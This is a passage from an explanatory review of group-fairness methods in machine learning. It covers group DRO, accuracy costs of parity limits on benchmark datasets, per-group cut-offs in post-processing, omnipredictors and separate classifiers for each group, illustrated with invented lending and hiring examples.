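|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 97.3 | 60.0 | 97.4 | 76.9 |
| Standard | CelebA | 94.8 | 41.1 | 94.7 | 41.1 |
| Standard | MultiNLI | 82.5 | 65.7 | 82.0 | 66.4 |
| Strong penalty | Waterbirds | 95.7 | 21.3 | 96.6 | 84.6 |
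| Strong penalty | CelebA | 95.8 | 37.8 | 93.5 | 86.7 |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 93.8 | 6.7 | 93.2 | 86.0 |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 94.6 | 25.0 | 91.8 | 88.3 |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 82.8 | 66.0 | 81.4 | 77.7 |

With standard training, both methods reached at least 99% accuracy on every training group. On new cases, group DRO clearly improved the worst group only for Waterbirds, with a gain of less than one point on MultiNLI and none on CelebA. The other rows use regularisation, which keeps the network from fitting the training data perfectly. The strong penalty discourages large network weights, with a coefficient 1,000 to 10,000 times the usual one, and early stopping ends training after a few passes through the data. Accuracy then has to fall somewhere. With ordinary training it fell on the rare groups, while group DRO protected those groups and lowered average accuracy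 by at most 3 points. The strong penalty did not help on MultiNLI.

Even with regularisation, small groups lose more accuracy than large ones between training and new cases. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, accuracy dropped by 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore suggest adding C/√n_k to each group's training loss, where n_k is the number of training cases in the group and C is a constant that the developer tunes. This adds about four times as much to the loss of a group of 56 as to that of a group of 1,000, so training pushes the small group's loss further down.

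Parity limits have the same weakness. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *FIFA*, trained image networks on CelebA and found that the gap in equalised odds changed more than ten times as much as the classification error between the training data and new cases. Equalised odds depends on error rates within each combination of sex and label, and the rarest combination has few cases. Their remedy changes the training loss so that the network must classify the smaller groups with a larger margin.

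### What researchers have found since

Well-tuned group DRO has been hard to beat when the developer knows the groups. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) compared it with eight other published methods and the paper's own. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 90.6% on Waterbirds, where the best method reached 90.8%, and 89.3% on CelebA, where the best reached 91.0%.

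Some newer methods need much less computation. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) keeps an ordinary network and retrains only its final layer on held-out data. The version that Jo and colleagues tested matched group DRO on Waterbirds, with 90.2%, but reached only 80.7% on CelebA.

These scores may be too optimistic for a developer with little data. Developers choose the strength of a penalty and when to stop training by checking the worst group's accuracy on a validation set. According to the 2022 paper, earlier methods had validation sets with many minority cases. If a validation set has only 20 cases from the smallest group, one extra error lowers that group's accuracy by 5 points, so the developer can hardly tell a setting with 80% accuracy from one with 90%. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations,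 Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested methods with small validation sets that had the same imbalance as the training data, and found that choosing settings this way was unreliable. The most consistent method in their tests adds altered copies of the training images, made to expose the network's reliance on the misleading clue.

Group DRO is also used with language models. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) groups problems by how often the model currently solves them, so a problem can change groups during training.

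### Wrong and missing group labels

Errors in the group labels can hide a breach of a limit. Suppose 20% of the cases recorded as B really belong to A, and the errors are unrelated to how hard a case is to classify. The measured loss of c1 on B is then 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.34, which is under the limit of 0.35 even though the true loss is 0.40. Collecting more data with the same errors would not help.

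Software can guess missing group labels. Delzer and Bender used a tool that clusters images by the features that drove a network's decisions, but it struggled when the features were complex or when one group was very small, which is when the labels matter most.

*Fair for All* (2020) does not use group labels. Its proportional fairness classifier is the mixture of allowed classifiers that maximises the sum, over all training cases, of the log probability of a correct decision. The logarithm falls steeply near zero, so the mixture avoids being almost always wrong about anyone. *Fair for All* proves that if some allowed classifier is right about every member of a group, the mixture's accuracy on that group is at least the group's share of the data, which is the most any method can guarantee in general.

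To prove this, let u_i be the probability that the mixture is right about case i, and let n be the number of cases. If shifting a little probability to another classifier h cannot raise the sum of the logarithms of the u_i, then the sum of 1/u_i over the cases that h gets right is at most n. If h gets a whole group of m cases right, the harmonic mean of the u_i in that group is therefore at least m/n. The ordinary mean is never below the harmonic mean, so the mixture's average accuracy on the group is also at least m/n.

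In the paper's example, job candidates have two measured traits. One trait predicts the right job for women and the other for men, but nobody recorded anyone's sex. A classifier that uses the first trait is right about every woman and half the men. An even mixture of this classifier and the one that uses the second trait is right about 75% of each group, with the same overall accuracy. The general guarantee is weak for small groups, since a group with 1% of the data is guaranteed an accuracy of only 1%.

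### Change within a group

All these guarantees assume that each group's new cases resemble its old ones. Jo and colleagues tested what happens when this fails by changing only the blond men in CelebA, so that none wore glasses in the training data and all did in the test data. The worst-group accuracy of group DRO fell from 89.3% to 59.8%, while its average accuracy fell only from 92.6% to 92.4%.

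The split is deliberately extreme, and a milder one lowered accuracy less. When the water birds on land were all waterfowl in training and all seabirds in the test, group DRO reached 91.7%, compared with 94.1% on the ordinary dataset with corrected labels.

Their own method trains the network to withstand small shifts in its internal representation of each case, and allows larger shifts for smaller groups. It reached 72.1% on the blond men with glasses, better than group DRO but far below the 90.4% it reached without the change.

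### People who adapt to the classifier

People may also change their features once they know the rule. In an invented example, a bank scores applicants from 0 to 100, the scores are spread evenly in both groups, and only applicants who score at least 60 would repay. Members of A can raise their score by up to 10 points without becoming more likely to repay, and members of B cannot. A cut-off of 60 makes no errors on past data. Once the bank announces it, members of A with true scores between 50 and 60 raise their scores enough to get loans, and the loss on A rises to 0.10.

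| Cut-off | Loss on A | Loss on B | Average, if A is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 65 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 70 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

A bank that allows for this behaviour and minimises the average loss picks 70, and its only errors are then refusing creditworthy members of B. The minimax choice is 65.

Diana, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and Vakilian (2024), in *Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification*, solve the minimax problem when people can change their features in response to the classifier, and how hard this is depends on their group. If the classifier is random, an applicant who would change their features to be sure of passing may not do so for half a chance of passing, so the loss of a mixture is no longer the average of its classifiers' losses. They restore the average by having the decision-maker draw one classifier and publish it before anyone responds.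 The usual game between learner and regulator then works, and the number of training runs grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. But the group losses are then averages over the draw, and the one classifier that people face can be much worse for some group than its average.

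## How much accuracy do group limits cost on real data?

A limit rules out some classifiers, so the best classifier within the limit is never more accurate on the training data than the best classifier overall. To measure the difference on new cases, researchers train one classifier with the limit and one without it, then compare them on records kept out of training. Parity limits between two groups have usually lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points when the decision is yes-or-no. Strict ceilings on false positives have lowered it much more, and so have limits that cover many groups and classes.

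### The early experiments

In 2018, Agarwal and colleagues tested their exponentiated-gradient method on four datasets:

| Dataset | Records | What the classifier predicts | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48,842 | whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year | sex; in another test, sex and race |
| COMPAS | 7,918 | whether a defendant will reoffend | race |
| Law School | 20,649 | whether a student will eventually pass the bar exam | race |
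| Dutch census | 60,420 | whether a person has a prestigious occupation | sex |

The experiments used a random 75% of each dataset for training and the rest for testing. The limits required each group's approval rate, or its error rates, to be within a tolerance of the overall rate, and the tolerance ranged from 0.001 to 0.1.

They compared the results with three older methods. Reweighting changes the weights of the training examples so that group and label are statistically independent. Relabelling trains an ordinary classifier, changes the labels of examples near its dividing line until the groups have equal shares of favourable labels, and trains again. Post-processing adjusts the output of a finished classifier.

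Almost every method removed much of the disparity with little loss of accuracy, although error rose proportionally more on the Dutch census data. Disparity varied far more than error. Exponentiated gradient generally matched or beat the other methods. Relabelling was often worse than another method on both error and disparity, and reweighting often left substantial disparity. Post-processing removed the disparity to within statistical error, but was sometimes less accurate than exponentiated gradient at a similar disparity.

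Every classifier in this comparison had the person's group as a feature, because post-processing requires it. A classifier that knows the group can treat each group separately, so a lender who is not allowed to use sex or race could lose more accuracy under the same limit.

### Why closing a gap can be cheap

Suppose a classifier gives an applicant a 55% chance of repaying and approves her. Refusing her instead raises the expected number of errors by 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10. A training method that closes a gap between groups changes decisions like this one first, so closing the first part of the gap adds few errors.

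On the COMPAS data, accuracy fell from 67.5% to 66.5% when Boubekraoui and colleagues imposed demographic parity in 2026, and the gap between the groups fell from 0.174 to 0.041. If the groups were equally large, reducing the gap by 0.133 would mean changing at least 6.7% of all decisions. If exactly that many changed, the lost point of accuracy would equal 0.15 extra errors per changed decision on average, so the original classifier would have been right on only 58% of those decisions.

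A better classifier would lose more accuracy under parity. If a perfect classifier has to approve equal shares of two equally large groups, of whom 75% and 60% would repay, it must get at least 7.5% of all cases wrong, because every changed decision is a new error. Parity therefore lowers accuracy only slightly on COMPAS partly because no one can predict reoffending well from those records. Boubekraoui and colleagues warn that their limits may lower accuracy when the underlying classifier is a random forest or boosted trees, which are more complex than logistic regression.

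### A ceiling on false positives

Diana and colleagues used a different limit on COMPAS. They capped each group's false positive rate, because a false positive can put someone in prison by mistake, and minimised the overall error under that cap.

| Cap on every group's false positive rate | Overall error |
|---|---|
| None (the highest group rate is then about 0.37) | at most about 0.325 |
| 0.05 | 0.39 |
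| 0 | 0.44 |

The first error is an upper bound on the lowest possible average error, because their minimax classifier had no group error above about 0.325 on the same data. A cap of 0.05 therefore raises that minimum by at least six percentage points.

At the strictest cap, 0.05, the classifier in the last row does only a little better than predicting that nobody will reoffend. That prediction also meets the cap, and its error is the share of people who do reoffend, about 44%. Under this cap, false positives make up at most 0.05 × 0.56 = 2.8% of all cases. The rest of the classifier's error, at least 36% of all cases, comes from missing more than four in five of the people who reoffended.

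These errors are on the training data. On another dataset, of internet traffic, Diana and colleagues held back a quarter of the records. The largest group error under minimax was 0.0022 on the training records and 0.0029 on the held-back ones. The increase is tiny in absolute terms, but a different group had the largest error on the held-back records.

### Ten datasets in 2026

Boubekraoui and colleagues tested their extension of exponentiated gradient on three yes-or-no tasks and seven tasks with three to five classes. They split each dataset into ten parts and tested on each part in turn, after training on the other nine. In the table, "before" is ordinary logistic regression and "after" is the same method under limits for both demographic parity and equalised odds. The parity gap is the largest difference between the two groups in the share of people who receive any one prediction.

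| Prediction task | Accuracy of always giving the most common answer | Accuracy before → after | Parity gap before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: high income | 75.7% | 83.6% → 82.9% | 0.185 → 0.077 |
| COMPAS: reoffending | 54.4% | 67.5% → 67.0% | 0.174 → 0.063 |
| German Credit: credit risk | 70.0% | 75.2% → 74.6% | 0.212 → 0.155 |
| Law School: admission score | 41.6% | 66.6% → 68.3% | 0.083 → 0.046 |
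| Contraceptive method | 42.7% | 60.6% → 61.0% | 0.117 → 0.053 |
| Drug use | 52.9% | 68.7% → 68.2% | 0.213 → 0.128 |
| Severity of Parkinson's disease | 44.6% | 47.3% → 47.9% | 0.214 → 0.083 |
| Wine quality | 45.3% | 45.4% → 45.7% | 0.115 → 0.053 |
| Obesity | 23.5% | 66.8% → 62.3% | 0.050 → 0.061 |
| Crime rate of a community | 23.8% | 47.4% → 42.6% | 0.382 → 0.233 |

On eight of the ten datasets, accuracy fell by less than one point or rose. The exceptions are the two datasets with five classes. On the obesity data, accuracy fell by 4.5 points and the parity gap did not shrink, but the gap between the groups in correct predictions shrank from 0.573 to 0.316.

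The second column helps in judging the size of these losses. On Adult, a rule that predicts a low income for everyone is right 75.7% of the time and treats women and men identically. Logistic regression is 7.9 points more accurate, and the combined limits reduced that gain by 0.7 points. A limit on demographic parity alone cut the gap to 0.018 but reduced the gain by 1.9 points, or about a quarter. On the crime data, the parity limit alone lowered accuracy from 47.4% to 34.3%, which removed more than half of the classifier's advantage over the constant rule.

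The wine result is nearly meaningless. Logistic regression was only 0.1 points more accurate than always predicting the most common quality, so there was almost no gain in accuracy for the limit to reduce.

Reducing one gap can also widen another. On Adult, the parity limit alone raised the gap between women and men in the share of correct predictions, among people with the same true class, from 0.140 to 0.269. Such a rise is expected from the conflict between the two kinds of limit, since women and men have different rates of high income. The combined limits reduced the gap only to 0.119, while a limit on equalised odds alone reduced it to 0.042.

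### More groups, more classes and tighter limits

*Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* measures how the accuracy lost to a group limit grows with the number of groups and classes. It uses CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, to compare an image network trained with an equalised-odds limit of 0.05 to one trained without it. The groups combine up to three attributes (young, male, black hair), and the classes combine two to four others, such as smiling and having a big nose.

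| Groups | Classes | Accuracy without → with the limit | Largest gap without → with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 75.8% → 75.2% | 0.146 → 0.059 |
| 4 | 8 | 63.5% → 58.5% | 0.437 → 0.091 |
| 8 | 16 | 56.3% → 48.9% | 0.714 → 0.348 |

The loss in accuracy rises from 0.5 to 7.4 points, and the result moves further from the limit. There are two reasons for caution. The numbers of groups and classes increase together, so the test can't separate their effects. The gap is also the largest of many comparisons, one for each combination of group, true class and predicted class, with 32 combinations in the first row and 2,048 in the last. Some combinations contain few photographs, and the largest of 2,048 noisy estimates tends to be high even if the true gaps are small.

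Tomar's census tests, where equalised odds cost even more, also used combinations of race and sex as groups.

Very tight limits don't hold exactly on new cases either. Another test in the same 2026 paper set a parity limit of 0.001 on four datasets. The parity gap on new cases was 0.005 on Adult and 0.026 on ACSIncome, a set of 1.66 million US census records with five race groups and five income bands. Using a single classifier instead of a random mixture changed accuracy by less than one point on every dataset but slightly widened the gap on three of the four.

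### Training minimises a stand-in for the error rate

Adding a limit cannot improve the best possible result on the training data, but accuracy on the law school data rose by 1.7 points. On the crime data, the classifier under both limits was 8.3 points more accurate than the one under the parity limit alone. With the same tolerance, every classifier that meets both limits also meets the parity limit, so an exact method given only the parity limit would have found a classifier at least as good on the training data.

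Test results can depart from this rule by chance or because a limit reduces overfitting, but 8.3 points is a lot. Inexact training is a more likely explanation. Developers usually minimise the log-loss, a smooth substitute for the error rate. The log-loss of a case is −ln q, where q is the probability the model gives to the case's true class.

The stand-in can prefer the classifier that makes more mistakes. Take ten cases and two invented models:

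- The cautious model gives the true class a probability of 0.6 in every case. It makes no errors, and its average log-loss is 0.51.
- The confident model gives the true class 0.95 in nine cases and 0.3 in the tenth. It makes one error, and its average log-loss is 0.17.

Training on log-loss picks the confident model. The same problem affects the group weights. If group A had the cautious predictions and group B had the confident ones, a method that updates its weights by log-loss would put more weight on A, even though the only error is in B.

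How closely the trade-off in log-loss matches the trade-off in error rate varies by dataset. Diana and colleagues plotted overall loss against the largest group loss for a Portuguese bank's marketing calls, and the curves for log-loss and error rate had similar shapes. On records of 395 school pupils, the log-loss curve was smooth, but the error rate moved erratically, and the overall error and the largest group error often fell together. On a true trade-off curve, one can fall only if the other rises, so the classifiers with the lowest log-loss were not the ones with the fewest errors.

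The marketing data also show that a difference in error can come from the training routine rather than the fairness requirement. The groups were 12 occupations. Minimax training with logistic regression gave a largest group error of 0.22, with other groups as low as 0.07, while equal-error training gave every group an error of about 0.29. Equal-error training used the paired regression classifier, which accepts negative weights. When Diana and colleagues ran minimax with that classifier, it also gave every group an error near 0.29, so they attribute the difference to the training routine.

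OptFair, the method in the 2026 paper with the CelebA test, uses a better stand-in. Its loss is calibrated, meaning that the exact minimiser makes the same decisions as the best classifier for the current multipliers. Each training example counts towards every class, with a weight that combines the true label and the multipliers. Adding a constant to all the weights keeps them positive without changing their order. For example, adding 1.5 to weights of 0.6, 0.5 and −1 gives 2.1, 2.0 and 0.5. The second class stays almost as good as the first, whereas the method of Boubekraoui and colleagues would treat it as no better than the third. The calibration guarantee still assumes that training finds the best of all possible scoring functions, which a network of limited size can only approximate.

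### Labels that record past decisions

All these accuracy figures measure agreement with the recorded label. The Dutch census label is whether a person has a prestigious occupation, which depends partly on whom employers chose to hire. The COMPAS data come from arrests, so a person who commits a crime and is never arrested for it counts as someone who did not reoffend.

If labels are wrong more often for one group, a limit can seem to lower accuracy when it actually raises it, or the reverse. Suppose 40 of 100 women are suited to a job, but past employers hired only 30 of them. A classifier that copies the records selects those 30, so its measured accuracy is 100% but its true accuracy is 90%. If a parity limit makes it also select the ten suited women who weren't hired, its measured accuracy falls to 90% and its true accuracy rises to 100%.

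| The ten extra women | Measured accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All suited to the job | 90% | 100% |
| None suited to the job | 90% | 80% |

Boubekraoui and colleagues set out to correct classifiers that learn from biased data, but they measure accuracy against the labels in the same data. The measured loss is ten points whether true accuracy fell or rose by ten, and nothing in the dataset could show which happened, so their small losses are reassuring only to someone who trusts those labels.

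A bigger sample from the same source doesn't help with this. Researchers need better labels for at least some cases, such as independent assessments of people whom past decision-makers turned down.

### Small and old benchmark datasets

Much of the evidence comes from a few datasets that researchers have reused for years. Adult, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, comes from the 1994 US census, when that was a much higher income than it is today. The Communities and Crime dataset, which Diana et al. and Boubekraoui et al. both use, combines the 1990 census with crime figures from 1995. A loss of accuracy measured on such data may not hold for today's population.

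Several datasets are also too small to measure a one-point drop in accuracy. German Credit has 1,000 records, so the fall from 75.2% to 74.6% amounts to six people. Accuracy had a standard deviation of about five points across the ten test sets.

Comparing the accuracy lost to group limits across these papers is unreliable even when the datasets share a name, because the records, inputs and prediction tasks can differ. For COMPAS, Agarwal and colleagues used 7,918 records, Diana and colleagues 4,904, and Boubekraoui and colleagues 6,167. Diana and colleagues list 9 features and Boubekraoui and colleagues 399, while Agarwal and colleagues include the COMPAS risk scores themselves as inputs. For the law school data, one study's task is predicting whether students pass the bar exam, and another's is predicting an admission score.

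Some tasks have little to do with fairness. In the wine data, the two protected groups are types of wine. The CelebA groups and classes were created because, as the 2026 paper notes, fairness benchmarks rarely have many groups or many classes.

Newer datasets solve the problems of size and age. ACSIncome uses recent census records, and ENEM has about 1.4 million results from Brazilian college entrance exams, with race as the protected attribute. But the task in ACSIncome is still to predict what people earn, so the labels treated as correct include the effects of any past pay discrimination.

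## Can an existing predictor be adjusted instead of retrained?

Training under limits can take many runs, and a decision-maker who bought the predictor from someone else may not be able to retrain it. Post-processing changes only the rule that turns the predictor's output into a decision. It needs labelled cases from each group to measure error rates, and most versions also require knowing each new person's group.

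### Correcting a yes-or-no classifier

Suppose a bank has only each applicant's sex and the classifier's answer. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, show how to achieve equalised odds from these. The new rule consists of four probabilities: for each sex, the chance of approving someone the classifier approved and the chance of approving someone it refused.

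In an invented case, a classifier approves 80% of the men who would repay and 10% of those who would default. For women the figures are 60% and 20%. Half of each group would repay, so the error rate is 15% for men and 30% for women.

By varying the probabilities, the bank can give each group any pair of rates in a four-sided region. The corners are the rates from using the classifier, doing the exact opposite, approving everyone and refusing everyone. Equalised odds requires both groups to have the same pair, so the pair must lie in both regions. A linear program finds the one with the lowest error. Here the women's region lies inside the men's, and the best common pair is the one women already have. The bank therefore refuses a random two sevenths of the men the classifier approved and approves a random seventh of the men it refused.

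The men's error doubles to 30% and nothing changes for women, which is levelling down. Hardt and colleagues defend the method by its incentives: poor predictions about women now hurt the bank, so it has a reason to collect better data on them. But the method also harms the creditworthy men whom the bank refuses at random. Equal opportunity, which equalises only the true positive rates, does less damage. If the groups are the same size, the bank refuses a quarter of the men the classifier approved, and the men's error is about 24%.

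### Why the best rule is a cut-off for each group

The bank can do better if the predictor gives each applicant a probability η of repaying. Approving an applicant is a mistake with probability 1 − η and refusing is a mistake with probability η, so without limits on the group losses the bank should approve everyone with η above 0.5.

Now suppose that half of the N applicants are women and that the men's approval rate may exceed the women's by at most 0.10. Let the bank pay a multiplier λ for each unit of this gap. One more approved man raises the men's rate by 2/N, which adds 2λ/N to the charge, while one more error adds 1/N to the error rate. Approving a man is therefore worthwhile if

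(1 − η) + 2λ < η, which means η > 0.5 + λ

Approving a woman narrows the gap, so the cut-off for women is 0.5 − λ. The bank therefore uses a separate cut-off for each group, and only has to find the λ at which it just meets the limit.

If the men's probabilities are spread evenly from 0.2 to 1 and the women's from 0 to 0.8, the results are:

| Limit on the gap | Cut-off for men | Cut-off for women | Men approved | Women approved | Error |
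|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 62.5% | 37.5% | 28.75% |
| 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 55% | 45% | 29.2% |
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 50% | 50% | 30.0% |

Celis, Huang and colleagues (2018) prove the general version in *Classification with Fairness Constraints*. Each limit on a rate among a fixed set of people adds one correction to the score, and the best multipliers can be found by solving a convex problem, without further training. For a limit on true positive rates, the correction applies only if the applicant would repay, so it grows with η. The cut-off becomes 1 / (2 − λ/s) for men and 1 / (2 + λ/s) for women, where s is the share of all applicants who belong to that group and would repay.

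The theorem doesn't cover ties. If 1,000 applicants have exactly the cut-off probability, the bank may have to approve some of them and refuse the rest. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* handles this case by letting the rule choose at random between tied decisions.

The derivation also assumes that η is the true probability. If it is, post-processing does as well as retraining, as Hardt and colleagues show for equalised odds. But if the predictor gives the same probability to two women of whom only one is likely to repay, no cut-off can separate them, while a better-trained predictor might.

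### When the best rule picks the least promising people

Predictive parity requires the same PPV in every group, so that approved women and approved men repay equally often. Celis and colleagues make this limit linear by fixing a single range that must contain every group's PPV. They try a series of ranges and keep the best result.

Requiring equal positive predictive value (PPV) across groups can force a bank to refuse its most reliable applicants. Suppose half the men have a probability of repaying of 0.9 and the other half 0.6, while half the women have 0.6 and the other half 0.2. The PPV for women can't exceed 0.6, and the PPV for men can't fall below it. If the bank must lend to some members of each group, both PPVs must be 0.6. The bank can then approve only applicants with a probability of 0.6, and must refuse every man with 0.9.

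Baumann, Hannák and Heitz, in *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, prove that such an upside-down cut-off can be the best rule under predictive parity, though not under demographic parity or equal opportunity. If the decision-maker also equalises the false omission rate (the share of refused people who would have repaid), then in every group but one the best rule refuses some people who are more promising than others it accepts.

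### Choosing the error rates first

With several limits at once, Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, search over error rates instead of cut-offs. Moving a group's cut-off from 1 to 0 traces its ROC curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. Randomising between cut-offs fills in the area under the curve's outer edge. The method then works as follows:

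1. Choose a central value for the PPV and require every group's PPV to be close to it. All the limits are now linear.
2. Use a linear program to find the rates for each group that meet the limits with the fewest errors.
3. Repeat for a grid of central values and keep the best rates.
4. Build a classifier with those rates by taking a rule with a cut-off for each group and replacing some of its decisions with a weighted coin toss. Choose the cut-offs so that the coin changes as few decisions as possible.

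In the case with four probabilities, the coin would decide for three sevenths of the men and approve one third of them.

The tests set limits of 0.05 on the gaps between groups in approval rates, true positive rates, false positive rates and PPV, which amounts to demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive parity together. COMPAS had two groups and ACSIncome had five. The figures are averages over 50 runs on new cases.

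| | COMPAS: before → after | ACSIncome: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 68% → 61% | 79% → 69% |
| Gap in approval rates | 0.28 → 0.05 | 0.25 → 0.05 |
| Gap in true positive rates | 0.27 → 0.03 | 0.24 → 0.05 |
| Gap in false positive rates | 0.19 → 0.05 | 0.09 → 0.03 |
| Gap in PPV | 0.07 → 0.07 | 0.23 → 0.07 |
| Gap in false omission rates (no limit) | 0.03 → 0.15 | 0.08 → 0.23 |

Even rates chosen with knowledge of the test cases gave an accuracy of 62% on COMPAS and 69% on ACSIncome, so the method itself causes little of the loss. Most of it comes from requiring predictive parity. An older method that limited only the approval gap had an accuracy of 67% on COMPAS and kept the gaps in true and false positive rates below 0.05, but its PPV gap was 0.15. On ACSIncome, its accuracy was 78% and its PPV gap was 0.35.

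Jiang and Dobriban report that their method intervened in only 6% of decisions on COMPAS and 3% on ACSIncome. These figures count the decisions that the coin reverses after the cut-offs have moved. They can't be the share of the original classifier's decisions that changed, because changing 3% of decisions can't lower accuracy by ten points.

Limiting the gap in false omission rates as well makes the results much worse. With limits of 0.10 on the gaps in true positive rates, PPV and false omission rates, accuracy on ACSIncome fell from 78% to 57%, and the gap in approval rates rose from 0.24 to 0.48.

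### Why approximate limits are possible

These three kinds of parity contradict one another when they must hold exactly and base rates differ. Small tolerances are enough to avoid the contradiction, as invented error rates for the two base rates in Chouldechova's data show:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Would reoffend | 51% | 39% |
| True positive rate | 0.40 | 0.44 |
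| False positive rate | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Labelled high risk | 26.3% | 22.0% |
| PPV | 0.78 | 0.78 |

Every gap is below 0.05. The errors are 36.5% and 26.7%, against 51% and 39% for a rule that labels nobody high risk. The higher false positive rate among Black defendants offsets their higher base rate, which keeps the PPVs equal. Keeping every gap small becomes harder as base rates move apart, and the predictor must be accurate enough to reach the chosen rates.

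### One predictor for objectives chosen later

A hospital may train a predictor before it knows how many beds it will have or which parity rule will apply. Gopalan, Kalai and others introduced omnipredictors for the version of this problem without such limits. An omnipredictor is a single predictor that a decision-maker can use, for any loss in a large family, to make decisions nearly as good as those of the best rule in a benchmark family C.

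Limits make this harder because decisions then depend on one another. Whether a patient gets a bed depends on how many others need it more, not only on her own probability. *Omnipredictors for Constrained Optimization* (Hu, Livni-Navon and colleagues, 2022) handles this by treating the predictions as if they were the true probabilities. The decision-maker takes a sample of people without labels, assumes that someone with a prediction of 0.3 has a positive label 30% of the time, and finds the best decisions within the limits for this simulated population. This problem is small because everyone in the same group with the same prediction is treated the same way. In the real population, the resulting decisions are guaranteed to have an objective at most ε worse than that of the best rule in C that obeys the limits, and to exceed each limit by at most ε.

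The predictor p must meet two kinds of condition. One is group calibration, which Kleinberg and colleagues also required of risk scores, but it isn't enough on its own. Suppose half of a group own homes, 80% of the owners would repay, and 20% of the others would. Predicting 0.5 for everyone is calibrated, but no rule based on that prediction has an error below 50%, while a benchmark rule that approves only owners has an error of 20%.

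Group multiaccuracy rules this out. It requires, for every rule c in C,

Σ_i | E[(y − p(x)) × c(x) × 1(x in group i)] | ≤ a small tolerance

where y is the true label, 1 or 0, and the last factor is 1 for members of group i and 0 for everyone else. In other words, the prediction errors in each group must not line up with the decisions of any benchmark rule. For the owners rule, the group's term is 0.15 times the group's share of the population. Group multicalibration requires the same separately among people with the same prediction. Level-set multiaccuracy requires the errors in each group to average out among the people to whom c gives the same decision.

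| Objectives and limits | Condition, besides group calibration |
|---|---|
| Convex, with a gap between the losses for the two labels that is linear in the decision (squared error, budgets, demographic parity, equalised odds) | Group multiaccuracy |
| Any convex and Lipschitz functions | Group multicalibration |
| Any functions with bounded losses, if there are finitely many decisions and the rule may randomise | Group level-set multiaccuracy |

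Hu and colleagues give counterexamples showing that the versions without groups are too weak. They also extend the results to any Lipschitz combination of such averages, including objectives like the largest group loss.

The groups must be disjoint, and the developer must know them before training the predictor. The guarantee is also weak for small groups, because the formula averages over the whole population. *Panprediction* (2025) extends omniprediction to losses measured on overlapping groups.

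Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* that an omnipredictor for problems without limits doesn't have to be right on average. Suppose half of all applicants would repay, and the pattern is too complex for any benchmark rule to do better than guessing. Predicting 0.5 for everyone is then as good as the benchmark. Raising the prediction to 1 for everyone who would repay can only improve decisions, but it raises the average prediction to 0.75, although only half of applicants would repay.

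This doesn't help a decision-maker with limits on losses. A bank that approved everyone based on these predictions would expect 25% of borrowers to default, but 50% would. Casacuberta and colleagues also show that a stronger guarantee, under which the predictor correctly forecasts how its decisions will compare with the benchmark, does require forms of both calibration and multiaccuracy.

### A separate classifier for each group

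In *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning*, Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues (2017) train a separate classifier for each group, which goes further than setting separate cut-offs. In the invented example, the rule that applies c1 to group A and c2 to group B is of this kind.

Using a separate classifier for each group can reduce loss substantially when the same feature predicts opposite outcomes in the two groups, as frequent changes of address might for rich and poor borrowers. If the outcomes are exactly opposite, a single linear classifier can't be right more than half the time in both groups, even with group membership as an input, because it gives the feature the same weight for everyone. Dwork and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, using one linear classifier or one decision tree of limited size instead of one per group raises the average loss by at least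 0.25.

The method trains on each group separately and keeps the most accurate classifier for each possible number of approvals. It then tries every combination of one classifier per group and picks the one with the best objective value. With two groups of 1,000 people there are about a million combinations, but each takes only a little arithmetic, and the training routine runs once per group.

The method finds the best combination if, for fixed numbers of approvals, fewer errors in a group never make the objective worse. Dwork and colleagues test this condition on an objective that mixes total loss and inequality:

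(1 − w)(ℓ_1 + ℓ_2) + w |ℓ_1 − ℓ_2| = 2w max(ℓ_1, ℓ_2) + (1 − 2w)(ℓ_1 + ℓ_2)

At w = 0.5, this is the minimax objective. Above 0.5, the total loss has a negative weight, which rewards levelling down. This has been compared to a teacher deliberately misteaching the stronger pupils to close a gap.

Splitting the data by group leaves small groups with few cases. Dwork and colleagues therefore add the other groups' cases at a lower weight, which they choose by testing on held-out data. On 45 public datasets, with an arbitrary yes-or-no feature in place of the sensitive one, this method lowered the loss much more often than it raised it. Without the added cases, a single shared classifier did clearly better than separate ones on a number of the datasets. In a small test on photographs of people in suits, separate and shared classifiers were equally accurate, at 94.5%.

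Using a separate classifier for each group requires that the groups not overlap. A Black woman belongs both to the group of Black people and to the group of women, and if those groups have different classifiers, the decision-maker has to choose which one applies to her. Defining groups by combinations, such as Black women, solves this, but Dwork and colleagues see no obvious place to stop dividing. The decision-maker must also know each person's group when making a decision.

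### When the rule may not use the group

If the rule can't see an applicant's sex, the multiplier argument still works, but the charge depends on the probability q that someone with these features is a man. In the bank's case, the cut-off becomes

0.5 + λ(2q − 1)

This is 0.5 + λ for someone who is certainly a man and 0.5 − λ for someone who is certainly a woman, as before, and in between for everyone else. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* gives the equivalent formula for any number of classes and groups.

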